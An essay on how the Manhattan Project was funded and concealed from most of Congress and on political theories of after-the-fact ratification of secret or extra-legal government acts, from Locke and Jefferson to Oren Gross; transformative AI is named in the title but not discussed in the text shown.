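# Approving Secret Wartime Technology Decisions After the Fact: The Atomic Bomb and Transformative AI

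## The secret decisions of 1942–1945 and who knew of them

The United States built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945 in the Manhattan Project, a secret Army program. Most members of Congress and nearly all of the public learned of it only after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. By then the government had spent about two billion dollars on a weapon that voters had never discussed. Officials kept the program secret because they feared that Germany might build a bomb first, and they could not consult the American public without also informing Germany.

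The case raises the problem in political theory of whether consent given after a decision can replace consent that nobody could give beforehand. Later secret programs have raised it again, and so may transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A few people did consent to the bomb beforehand, though, and how much their consent counts depends largely on who they were and what they had heard.

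### Terms

*Ratification* is approval given after an act by those whose approval was needed beforehand. If Congress had voted in the autumn of 1945 to approve the hidden spending, knowing what the money had bought, that would have been ratification. *Prior authorization* is approval given before an act by those entitled to give it. The clearest example for the bomb is Britain's consent to its use. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the weapon against anyone without the other's consent, and in the summer of 1945 the United States asked for Britain's consent and received it. *Acquiescence* is failure to object once an act is known, which only some people treat as approval. A House subcommittee acquiesced in February 1945 when it heard that an unexplained project had cost $1.2 billion and did not object.

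*Legitimacy* is a decision's rightful standing to bind people, as distinct from its legality, popularity or good results. Someone may believe that the bomb was lawful, popular and quick to end the war, and still doubt that a dozen officials had the right to commit the country to it. *Public acceptance*, which can exist without legitimacy, is people's approval or tolerance of a decision, as shown by polls or votes. For example, most Americans polled in August 1945 approved of the bombing.

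### Four decisions, not one

Different people made four decisions about the bomb at different times: whether to spend the money, whether to build the weapon, whether to use it on cities, and who would control it afterward. People who argue about "the decision" often treat these as one.

Congress controlled spending and voted the money mostly without knowing what it was for. President Roosevelt decided whether to build the bomb, on the advice of a very small group. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, listed the group's members in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942): Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, the chemist James Conant, and Bush himself. For discussions of money, Wallace also invited the budget director, Harold Smith.

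The decision to use the bomb on cities came much later and involved different people. In the spring of 1945 Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise on the new weapon. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members considered the risks of giving a warning: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the shock would be lost. They advised an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and advised keeping the project secret from the public until afterward.

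Postwar control was the most closely held matter, and even the inner circle could learn of a decision only after it was made. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill privately agreed to reject a proposal that they inform the world about the bomb with a view to international control. Bush found out afterward. In the *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) he reported telling Stimson that he was "much disturbed" because the president appeared to have negotiated with Churchill about postwar relations on the project without the advice of the Americans who had studied the subject.

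Someone could approve of one of these decisions without approving of the others. A taxpayer could think the money was well spent but the target was wrong. A senator could accept both the spending and the target but object to the private understanding with Britain. Anyone who claims that the country later approved "the bomb" therefore has to specify which of the four decisions it approved.

### Chronology

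- 9 October 1941. Roosevelt tells Bush to find out what a bomb would cost and indicates that he will find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).
- 16 December 1941. Wallace, Stimson and Bush meet with the budget director and agree to press ahead with research and pilot plants. Bush puts the cost of this stage at four or five million dollars, as Smyth recorded in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own technical history.
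- January 1942. Roosevelt approves the project. A history from OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, describes his note of 19 January, which told Bush to keep the report in his own safe.
- June 1942. The Army creates the Manhattan District to run the work.
- December 1942. The project's scientific leaders settle their plans for full-scale plants, and Roosevelt approves them, as Atomic Archive recounts.
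- 17 June 1943. Stimson telephones Senator Harry Truman and asks him not to inquire into a plant at Pasco, Washington.
- 18 February 1944. Stimson, Marshall and Bush brief three leaders of the House. Four senators hear a similar briefing in June.
- 25 February 1945. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reports to Stimson on growing trouble with Congress.
- 12 April 1945. Roosevelt dies. Truman, now president, receives his first full briefing on 25 April; it lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*.
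- May 1945. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee tour the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.
- 6 June 1945. Stimson gives Truman the Interim Committee's advice.
- 16 July 1945. The Army tests a bomb in New Mexico. The strike order follows on 25 July.
- 6 and 9 August 1945. American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The public learns of the project from official announcements, among them the *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*.

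No legislator was briefed until two years after Roosevelt gave his approval. By then the factories were under construction, and congressional leaders were asked to approve finishing the work.

### How the money moved

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, ran the project on a rule he called compartmentalization, which meant that each person should know only what the job required. He applied the rule to Congress too, and under it being a senator was not in itself a reason to be told. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, quotes the rule that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position."

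The rule held as long as the project could be funded with money that Congress had already appropriated for broader purposes. That was easy in the early years. The first committee on uranium sat within the Bureau of Standards, and Bush's civilian research office accounted for only $14.6 million over the whole course of the work, according to OSTI. When the Army joined in 1942, about 60 percent of the proposed budget for 1943, or $54 million, moved to the Corps of Engineers, according to Atomic Archive. The Corps drew on an appropriation called "Engineer Service, Army," from which the War Department allotted sums as the project needed them.

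This arrangement ended because the project became too expensive. For fiscal year 1945, which began in July 1944, its leaders expected to need at least $600 million. They could not take that much from existing accounts without someone noticing, so they had to ask for new money. They placed much of the request under a War Department heading called "Expediting Production," which could cover almost any effort to make weapons faster.

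Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes Groves's later explanation of how the request got through. The War Department told the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in advance where in the bill the money would be. Rayburn told the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. The three then assured selected appropriators that they had discussed the items with Stimson and Marshall, and asked the appropriators to let them pass without question. Everyone else got only the most general reasons. Groves put total spending at $2.191 billion through the end of 1946.

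The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson later searched for traces of the 1944 vote. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview about her search, puts the sum Congress authorized that year at $800 million. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no member who asked about it. One senator complained about a provision he thought had nothing to do with military spending. The committee's hearings covered topics such as cadet training, and no one commented on "expediting production."

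### The briefings of 1944

The first briefing took place in Rayburn's office on 18 February 1944. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson outlined the project's history, its cost so far and the total he expected. Bush explained the science and the weapon's likely destructive power. Marshall discussed its possible role in the strategy for winning the war. Rayburn, McCormack and Martin promised to support the project and get the money through committee without disclosing its purpose.

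In June, Stimson and Bush gave Senate leaders the same briefing, with the War Department's budget officer standing in for Marshall, who was away. They met majority leader Alben Barkley, minority leader Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Edmondson told Statecraft that one of the senators received his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with an instruction not to tell his staff where he was going.

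These seven men knew what the money was for and agreed to it. If any elected legislators authorized the bomb in advance, they did. But their authorization was weak. Nobody in Congress had chosen them to decide for the other members, who did not know there was anything to delegate. The seven were also poorly placed to judge what they heard. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had never come across the word "fission" before that meeting. Someone who learns of nuclear fission in the same hour he is asked to fund it can hardly assess the project, and can judge only whether to trust Stimson.

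Bush thought this was as it should be. In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, he argued that the most important ability of successful politicians is knowing whom to trust, and that Congress put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. His description of what happened is hard to fault, and it also shows how much the consent depended on trust in particular people.

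The seven heard about the weapon's power and its possible use in the war. Nothing in the accounts of the two meetings suggests that anyone asked them about bombing cities or about who should control atomic energy after the war. No one had yet chosen the targets, and Roosevelt had already made his first agreement with Churchill on the use of the weapon. The seven approved the spending and construction at most.

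### Members who asked

Truman was the first to press for answers. As a senator he chaired the committee that looked for waste and profiteering in war contracts, and in 1943 it came across the huge plant being built near Pasco, now better known as Hanford. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's slightly different account, Truman noticed millions of dollars flowing into "Expediting Production," asked Stimson to explain, and gave up when Stimson cited national security. In both versions, a committee charged with examining war spending dropped its inquiry at the request of the department it was examining.

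Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that Truman's investigators would soon look into an Army project in Washington State costing half a billion dollars. The Office of Censorship, which relied on the press to comply voluntarily, quickly got the item withdrawn. In June it had asked editors to print nothing about atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. A member of Congress who wanted to warn the public about the project would have had trouble finding a newspaper to print the story.

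By early 1945 the strain was evident, and Patterson described it to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February. The memorandum is the best single piece of evidence on what ordinary members of Congress knew, because Patterson wrote it at the time, for a colleague, and with no reputation to defend.

He began with the continuing problem of getting money from Congress while keeping the project secret. He and Marshall had testified off the record in closed sessions, mentioning the project "in a general way" as the reason the two appropriations had to be so large. Meanwhile, 120,000 people were working at the installations, and members of Congress heard about the project from constituents, along with rumors of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported "a growing restlessness and impatience" over the project's size and members' inability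 to get any official information about its nature.

Two weeks before, Patterson had gone to the House subcommittee that handled deficiencies, meaning requests for money beyond what Congress had already voted. The War Department was short of "Expediting Production" funds and wanted permission to transfer money from its other appropriations. Patterson told the members that the project was extremely secret, that the president had directed it, and that it was most important to winning the war. When they asked what it had cost so far, he said $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee showed no opposition.

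Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, was less cooperative. He regularly visited military sites to look for waste, and according to Statecraft he paid for the trips himself. A year earlier he had demanded to see the project, but Patterson had talked him out of it. Now he had written to Stimson. On 24 February Patterson and Groves went to the office of John Taber, another Republican appropriator, to meet Engel, Taber and a third member, Richard Wigglesworth.

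By his own account, Patterson reproached Engel for dictating a letter on such a subject to a stenographer and told the three men that he did not know the nature of the project. Instead of explaining it, he told them that Bush and others of the highest qualifications backed it, that the country's most capable industrial companies held the contracts, and that Groves gave it his entire time. Engel replied that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to inquire into the purposes of the department's spending. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

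Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson called most friendly, suggested that the department show Engel a rough table of costs for land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated that this might be enough, though he also badly wanted to see the Tennessee site. Patterson needed an answer from Stimson by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. He recommended showing the table, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being." He also suggested that the congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to visit the two main installations.

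Engel had asked about purposes, but the table would give him only details such as roads and housing. He might have used it to check whether someone was overpaying for housing, but not to decide whether the country should be making this weapon, since he would still not know that it was a weapon of a new kind. The War Department memorandum treats a member's claim to a right to know as a problem of timing and temperament, to be overcome before Wednesday. That attitude was understandable in February 1945, with the war unfinished and the bomb months away. Patterson was plainly not contemptuous of Congress, but he wanted its oversight to come later.

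Other accounts of the episode do not fully agree. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Engel called on Patterson on the 24th, and Stimson and Taber then met with Engel and persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising that he could see some "outside installations." Patterson's memorandum, written the next day, is the better source on the meeting of the 24th, and Stimson's talk with Engel may well have followed that meeting. Groves gave his version twenty years later in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes. He remembered spending most of an afternoon with Stimson on a letter to a congressman who threatened to make a speech about waste unless he could see Oak Ridge. The interviewer supplied Engel's name and Groves agreed. Groves said the letter "worked beautifully in every way." He also placed the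 threatened speech in the Senate, although Engel was a member of the House, so his details may be unreliable.

### The visit to Oak Ridge

Stimson and Groves concluded that more members of Congress would soon ask questions. On 10 April 1945 they went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen," in words quoted by the National Counterintelligence Center. Roosevelt had approved the plan for a congressional visit, but he died on 12 April, and the visitors waited until Truman had approved it too.

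In May, Rayburn helped choose five members of the House Appropriations Committee to visit the works: its chairman, Clarence Cannon, and George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. Groves and the district engineer showed them around for two days. They came back convinced that the government had spent the money well and ready to support the next year's request. Groves wrote that they even asked whether he needed more. Edmondson, who told Statecraft that some of Groves's statements should be read with some skepticism, could find no record of what Engel thought.

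Patterson had proposed a visit by members of both chambers, but no group of senators saw an atomic plant until after Japan's surrender. The House visit was real but limited oversight. Five experienced appropriators looked at the buildings and judged that the spending was not fraudulent. Their judgment came a few weeks before the Interim Committee gave its advice on targets and had no bearing on it.

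### How many legislators knew

Published counts of the legislators who knew vary. Pry gives seven, which matches the names from the two briefings. Statecraft's introduction says the secret was hidden from all but eight legislators, while Edmondson herself says "seven or eight." In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, Cynthia Kelly of the Atomic Heritage Foundation says "one or two key senators" knew and the rest of Congress did not. Pry also cites a magazine article that says Congress was not informed, and calls that a myth.

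Seven is the best-supported count of the members of Congress who heard in 1944 that the money was for an atomic bomb, because it rests on named people at dated meetings. That is a little over one percent of the 531 members. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as knowing. Several more members of the appropriations committees knew that an enormous secret project existed and that their leaders did not want them to ask about it. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked his committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for, and that the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. The story sounds embellished, but the mood it describes agrees with Patterson's memorandum. An unknown number of other members had heard rumors from home.

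More than 600,000 people worked on the project at one time or another, according to Scientific American, and most of them did not know its purpose either. American agents realized in February 1943 that Soviet intelligence was obtaining data from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, a year before Rayburn heard about the bomb. The project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, which was the main aim, and also from Congress.

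### Unlawful, or only undemocratic?

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law. Congress made appropriations, and the project spent them. The legal case looks fairly strong for the money voted from 1944 onward, because the leaders of both parties knew the purpose, the heading was broad enough to include it, and majorities passed the bills. Most members had no idea what "Expediting Production" meant, but that does not make the statute void, since legislators often vote for things they have not read.

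The legality of the earlier funding is more doubtful. A law dating from 1809 required appropriated funds to be spent only on the purposes for which Congress had voted them, and Edmondson describes the officials of 1942 and 1943 as siphoning money that was technically supposed to go to other things. A defender can answer that the Corps of Engineers exists to build things and was doing so. In July 1942, Congress also gave the president an emergency fund that he could spend "without regard to the provisions of law regulating the expenditure of Government funds" (U.S. Congress 1942). The act does not mention the bomb, and Groves named other accounts as his main sources, but it indicates how much discretion legislators were willing to grant in wartime. When Statecraft asked Edmondson whether anyone could later have claimed that Congress never appropriated the money, she said she had no idea and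 knew of no precedent.

Another clause of the Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of its spending from time to time. An entry labeled "Expediting Production" satisfies that clause only if the clause is read generously. Elmer Thomas, one of the seven who had known about the project, seems to have found this awkward. The catalogue of his papers at the University of Oklahoma describes a letter in which he asked Groves for a statement to include in a legislative history and mentioned the need to explain how the project could have used so large a sum without Congress knowing.

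The president could rely on his powers as commander in chief, in a war that Congress had declared, to build and use the weapon. No statute required him to ask Congress before adopting a new weapon or choosing a target. It is hard to argue that the project as a whole was unlawful, though a determined auditor might have rejected parts of the early funding.

The word "undemocratic" is easier to justify. Bush argued that members had consented to be led, and most of them probably had. Engel had not. He invoked the duty of his office and got a promise of a table and a guided tour. A system in which members consent by trusting their leaders needs some provision for those who don't, and in 1945 there was hardly any.

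Later approval can ratify a decision only if the decision needed approval that it did not get. If the appropriations and the war powers gave sufficient authority, then in law Congress and the public had nothing left to ratify, and their approval after Hiroshima only expressed support. Anyone who thinks it did more than that must hold that the decisions needed consent beyond what was legally required.

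## The case that later approval can make a secret decision legitimate

If the wartime decisions did need consent beyond what the law required, an old argument holds that it could still come afterward. In an emergency, an official may be unable to ask the people entitled to decide. He acts for them, tells them what he did, and leaves them free to condemn and punish him. If they approve, the act becomes theirs, because they are the same people whose vote would have authorized it beforehand. The writers who developed this argument were mostly thinking of officials who broke the law, which the Manhattan Project for the most part did not do. But the argument still applies to the project, because it depends on who had a right to a say.

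### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke made an early and influential version of this case in the *Second Treatise of Government*, published around 1690. Locke argued that legislators cannot foresee every danger and may move too slowly when one arrives. The executive therefore needs a power to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. He called this power prerogative and defined it as "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule." Locke reasoned that no rational person would submit to a ruler for his own harm, so the power has to rest on the people's permission. They let their rulers do certain things for the public good, and acquiesce in them "when so done."

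It is debatable how much the public's acquiescence contributes to legitimacy. The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, reads Locke as describing a general permission that the public grants in advance. On that reading, the people have already tacitly agreed to every proper use of the power, so nobody has to ask them about any particular use. Locke's remedy for abuse supports this reading, because a people that thinks its ruler has misused prerogative has no judge on earth to turn to and can only revolt. The words "when so done" place some of the consent after the act, but that consent is only an absence of objection.

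Locke's version easily covers a secret program because leaders have standing permission to act for the public good, but for the same reason later approval matters very little. If the bomb served the public good, Roosevelt already had the country's permission to build it in 1942, and the approval people expressed in August 1945 added nothing. If it did not, their approval could hardly make the decision legitimate. Locke also saw a danger in this permission, and repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because a worse successor will claim the same latitude.

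### Jefferson's guardian

Thomas Jefferson accepted the power Locke described but rejected the standing permission to use it. He had sent American diplomats to Paris to buy New Orleans and some land around it. In April 1803 they accepted Napoleon's offer to sell all of Louisiana. They had no authority to do so, and the $15 million price exceeded the federal government's entire annual budget. Jefferson also believed that the Constitution did not allow the government to acquire foreign territory. That August, in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge* (1803), he told his floor leader in the Senate what should happen next.

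He admitted that the purchase was unlawful, writing that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution." He wanted Congress to ratify the treaty, pay for it, and then ask the nation for an amendment approving what it had not authorized. He compared the government to a guardian who spends his ward's money on a valuable piece of neighboring land. When the ward comes of age, the guardian tells him, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me." If the ward disavows him, the guardian must get out of trouble as best he can.

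Much of the ratification view's appeal comes from this image of a guardian and his ward. The guardian claims no authority that he lacks. The ward's approval has value because he is free to refuse, and if he refuses, the guardian bears the consequences. Jefferson also thought that an act of indemnity, which frees officials from liability for unlawful acts they have already done, would "confirm & not weaken the Constitution" by marking its limits more strongly.

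Jefferson's own conduct fell somewhat short of this. As Gross points out, he made the admission in a private letter, and the amendment never came, so the public never got to judge what he had done. Congress had a real choice, because it considered the treaty before paying for the purchase. By August 1945, however, the two billion dollars for the atomic bomb had already been spent.

A later episode more closely resembles the way the bomb was funded. In 1807, while Congress was in recess, a British frigate attacked the American ship *Chesapeake*, and Jefferson bought munitions with money that Congress had not appropriated. He then asked Congress to approve the spending, explaining that waiting for its sanction "would have lost occasions which might not be retrieved." Lucius Wilmerding, in a 1952 article on presidents and the law that Gross relies on, found that members of both parties accepted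 the principle. Jefferson stated it more generally in letters of 1807 and 1810, writing that on great occasions a good officer must be ready to go beyond the strict lines of the law at his own peril and throw himself on the justice of his country.

### Little, Jackson and Lincoln

Captain George Little's case best matches Jefferson's description. During the naval hostilities with France at the end of the 1790s, Congress let the president order the seizure of American ships bound for French ports. President John Adams told his captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well. Little, who commanded the USS *Boston*, helped capture the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged vessel coming from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first leaned toward excusing Little but concluded that a presidential order could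 not legalize what was otherwise "a plain trespass." Three years later Congress paid Little's damages, interest and charges out of the Treasury.

The order of events matters. The injured owner won his case, and the statute kept the meaning Congress had given it, before Congress decided that an officer who had acted in good faith should not bear the loss. Gross stresses that Little could not have counted on Congress to cover it. But Little was obeying his president, rather than knowingly breaking the law and offering himself for judgment. His case therefore helps show how approval might work, but it is weak evidence about whether officials will volunteer for the risk.

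While General Andrew Jackson held New Orleans under martial law early in 1815, he ignored a writ of habeas corpus, a court order requiring him to justify holding a prisoner, and imprisoned Dominick Hall, the judge who had issued it. The court fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt, which he paid himself. President Madison refused to ratify what he had done. Congress repaid the fine with interest only in 1844, 29 years later, after Jackson had served two terms as president and retired. The long refusal is good evidence that a victorious general could not count on approval. The repayment is weaker evidence of approval, since it is hard to tell whether Congress was approving his use of martial law or thanking him in his old age.

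Abraham Lincoln's case is the most sweeping, and his admission was the most guarded. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, he called out the militia, enlarged the army, blockaded Southern ports and suspended habeas corpus in places. On 4 July he told a special session that these measures, "whether strictly legal or not," had answered a popular demand and a public necessity, and that he had trusted Congress to ratify them. He also said he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional power. Courts have since made this limit part of their doctrine of ratification. On 6 August Congress ratified his acts concerning the armed forces and the militia, and in 1863 it passed a broader law protecting officials from liability.

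Lincoln admitted much less with "whether strictly legal or not" than Jefferson did with "beyond the Constitution." By 1864 Lincoln was arguing that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to saving the nation, which would leave Congress nothing to forgive. Gross concedes that this claim proved the more influential one. Presidents since Lincoln have consistently said that their emergency acts were legal under powers they already held. By 2003 there were few recent examples of leaders following the distinguished founders of the tradition by admitting they had broken the law and asking for approval.

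### The extra-legal measures model

Gross set out to revive that tradition after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He was dissatisfied with both usual positions on emergencies. One is that the law stays the same in war as in peace, which he thought naive or hypocritical, since governments facing disaster will do what they think necessary. The other is to relax the law to fit the crisis, through special statutes or generous interpretation, and he thought such changes tend to outlast the crisis. Under his extra-legal measures model, the rules remain strict and officials sometimes break them openly.

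1. A danger is so extreme that an official believes only an unlawful act will protect the nation.
2. The official acts to advance the public good.
3. The official discloses the act "openly, candidly, and fully," including its unlawfulness, and gives reasons for it.
4. The public judges the act, either directly or through its representatives.
5. If the public condemns the act, or never reaches a decision, the official remains exposed to lawsuits, prosecution, impeachment or the loss of office.

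Gross's example is a prisoner who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will reveal its location only under torture. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute. He expects the police to torture the prisoner anyway, and wants them to admit it and face the consequences. Even if the public forgives them, he adds, the victim may still be able to claim compensation.

The public and the official make separate judgments because they are answering different questions. Gross uses Martha Nussbaum's terms to distinguish the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free of serious wrong. An act can be the best way to avert a disaster and still be wrong, and the public may punish it for that reason. In 1945 a citizen could have believed both that secret spending on the bomb had shortened the war and that the War Department should not have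 hidden it from Congress, so an opinion poll about the first belief would not have measured the second.

Silence does not count as approval in this model. If the public decides "not to decide," the official stays liable, so Gross requires much more than the acquiescence that satisfied Locke. He is less strict about the form of approval. Congress might pass an act of indemnity, or voters might reelect a president after a campaign in which the president's action was a major issue. He also mentions pardons, prosecutors who decline to bring charges, and juries that refuse to convict.

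The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2007), in *Secrets and Lies*, objects that a list this open is not a coherent account of ratification. He argues that no election is decided by one issue clearly enough to approve an illegal act, and that the executive branch, which controls prosecutions and pardons, probably committed the act itself. He calls Little's indemnity "the exception that proves the rule." These are fair criticisms of the looser methods, but they don't undermine the act of indemnity, because it requires a legislature to state what it is forgiving.

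*Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2006) argues that the law still binds an official who breaks it in a crisis, which is why he needs approval. The paper contrasts this position with that of Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who said of the American quarantine of Cuba in 1962 that law "simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power." Acheson's view was roughly that law has no place in a crisis, so he saw no breach to confess.

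The model needs one adjustment to apply to the atomic bomb. If the project was largely lawful, Stimson and Groves faced no serious prospect of prosecution for building the weapon, and there was no crime for which Congress needed to indemnify them. The two men could still lose their posts, their reputations and their future appropriations. The public could still have approved or condemned the decision, but the officials would have risked much less than Captain Little did.

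### Why approval should stay uncertain

An official who knew that approval would follow would have little reason to hesitate. Gross therefore wants the outcome to stay in doubt. The public may later decide that the danger was smaller than the official thought, that a lawful remedy existed, or that the value he violated was too important to give up in any circumstances. It may also judge wrongly. The graver the violation, the less confident he can be of approval, so only a very serious danger should persuade him to act.

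An official who expects to defend a choice in public will also tend to avoid choices he cannot defend. Gross thinks the public will want moral reasons as well as practical ones. This restraint is part of the case for approval afterward rather than beforehand. In the debate over torture, some lawyers proposed that judges issue warrants for it. Gross (2004), in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted*, argues that ratification by society after the act is preferable to a judge's permission before it. A warrant would remove the interrogator's personal risk.

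Critics might call this an unreasonable burden to place on someone trying to save a city. Gross intends the burden to be heavy, as he makes clear in *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2008), his chapter in a book edited by Victor Ramraj. One of its epigraphs contains the question of whether the burden would be so great that only perfectly extraordinary circumstances would induce anyone to act, followed by the answer "yes, that's the point."

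The deterrent works only if approval is in doubt, and in practice it often is not. Gross compares ratification with the government's habit of paying the damages when courts find its officers personally liable for violating the Constitution. He admits that payment has become practically automatic, but maintains that the logic of personal liability survives. That is not obvious, because an officer who knows that the Treasury will pay has little reason to fear being held liable.

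The Manhattan Project offers some evidence of how officials behave when they expect to be judged later. Stimson and Groves prepared for Congress's judgment by arranging the Oak Ridge tour. Expecting to account for the money made them more careful about appearances and perhaps about waste, but there is no sign that it made them reconsider the weapon.

### Breaking the law or stretching it

Gross's other main claim is that an admitted breach does less harm to the law than a clever interpretation. He relies on Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson wrote that a military order will probably not outlast the emergency, but a judicial opinion approving the order lasts indefinitely, and the principle in it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later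 official with a plausible claim of need. Wilmerding likewise wrote that an act legally done can always become a precedent.

An open breach sets no legal precedent, and an official who admits to breaking a rule acknowledges that the rule exists. Gross thinks judges benefit too, because they can enforce rights strictly without reading in exceptions for a future catastrophe. They know that in a real catastrophe officials will act anyway and ask for indemnity. Justice Joseph Story described much the same division of labor in 1824. The executive might have to take summary measures that the law did not provide for, and the legislature might indemnify it, but a court could decide only whether someone had broken the law.

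By this standard, the War Department handled the bomb's money wrongly. Because the money came under the "Expediting Production" heading, the department never had to admit to anything. A later department could copy the method and point out that Congress had voted the money the first time. If Stimson had spent unappropriated funds, as Jefferson did in 1807, and confessed in August 1945, the breach would have been worse, but Congress would have had a definite act to forgive or condemn. But the lawful route at least required the department to brief seven legislators and obtain a vote, and officials who thought themselves free to break the law might have done neither.

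Later approval can excuse an unlawful act or make it lawful, depending on how people give it. Congress excused Captain Little by paying the damages he owed, but the seizure remained unlawful, as the Supreme Court had found. Jefferson's proposed amendment would have gone further and made the Louisiana Purchase constitutional. Gross accepts that ratification can have either effect and would decide which it had case by case. He insists only that necessity alone never makes an unlawful act lawful.

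Excusing an official means deciding not to punish him for what he did, and a public can do that while regretting the act or wishing that someone else had made the decision. Later approval makes a decision legitimate only when people adopt the decision as their own. If Congress had thanked Groves and inquired no further, it would have excused him, but that alone would not show that it had adopted the bombing of Hiroshima.

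### A power without limits

Gross states one objection to his model about as strongly as his critics do: if officials may act outside the law, their power looks unlimited, because it sets legal limits aside. Other people may also follow the officials' example. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that a government that breaks the law breeds contempt for it and invites every man to become a law unto himself. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus makes a related charge, that the model leaves officials in a "legal black hole."

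Gross replies that the restraints are political and moral, and that these are the only ones that have ever worked in a crisis. He cites Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's attorney general, who remarked that the Constitution had never greatly bothered any wartime president. Gross argues that in a country with an old and respected constitution, officials will feel uneasy about breaking the law and the public will be suspicious of those who do. In response to Brandeis's worry, Gross thinks people lose more respect for law when a government declares whatever it likes to be legal than when it breaks the law.

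He concedes, though, that there is no limit on what the public may approve, so a frightened majority could ratify something monstrous. He considers exempting certain rights from ratification but rejects the idea as inconsistent with a theory that leaves judgment to the people. He falls back on Judge Learned Hand's remark that when liberty dies in people's hearts, no constitution or court can save it. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance to a minority harmed by what the majority approves.

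A narrower but more serious objection is that if an emergency can justify breaking any rule, it can justify breaking the rule that officials must disclose what they did. Gross acknowledges this in a footnote citing the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, but doesn't answer it directly there. His model does suggest an answer. An official who conceals an act never obtains approval for it, so he remains liable for as long as he keeps the secret and can be punished whenever it comes out. This threat deters officials only if they expect the secret to come out.

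### How long disclosure may wait

The historical cases offer little help with secrecy, because none of the acts stayed secret for long. The owner of the *Flying Fish* knew who had taken his ship, and Judge Hall knew who had jailed him. Jefferson in 1807 and Lincoln in 1861 acted without Congress because it was in recess, and everyone knew when the recess would end. In 1942 Congress was in session, but officials kept it uninformed because they thought telling it was dangerous, and they decided when that danger had passed.

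Chesterman doubts that a model built on candor can cover such acts. Officials keep them secret to avoid warning the enemy and embarrassing the country abroad. The people who carry them out are usually intelligence officers or soldiers, who do not stand for election. An admission would also serve as a confession at any later trial. He examines three American programs after 2001 (harsh interrogation, secret detention and warrantless wiretapping) and finds that public debate followed mainly from leaks, journalism and lawsuits. He thinks a legal system should convict officials who break the law for good reasons and then reduce the penalty. That would preserve a court's finding that the act was wrong, but it would not help with a decision that broke no criminal law.

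The bomb is a partial exception to his pattern. The government announced it within hours of using it, in statements prepared beforehand. It could hardly have avoided an announcement after destroying a city, but officials running a program with less visible results would not face the same pressure to disclose it. The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, would add that necessity alone does not give even well-founded secrecy democratic authority, although the state's use of it may be vindicated. People cannot authorize what the government will not tell them about. Someone who believes in ratification can agree with all of this and say that the authority comes later, when the government tells the public what it did.

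Supporters of this view disagree about how soon officials must explain their decisions. Wilmerding wrote that an officer should state his reasons to Congress "immediately." Gross would have officials give their reasons "after the crisis is over," which would allow the three-and-a-half-year delay in the case of the bomb and could allow much longer ones. He argues that emergencies rarely end cleanly, and cites a Senate committee that found in 1974 that the United States had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933. If officials may wait until a crisis ends to disclose a decision, and they also decide when the crisis has ended, they could postpone disclosure indefinitely.

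A stricter rule, still in the spirit of the model, would let officials delay disclosure only while disclosure would itself bring about the harm they are trying to prevent. Fear of a German bomb met that test in 1942 but no longer did by May 1945, when Germany surrendered. After that, the secrecy needed a different defense, chiefly that surprise would increase the weapon's effect on Japan. That defense may have been good enough, but it was a new reason for keeping a new decision secret, and accepting the old reason would not have committed the public to accepting this one.

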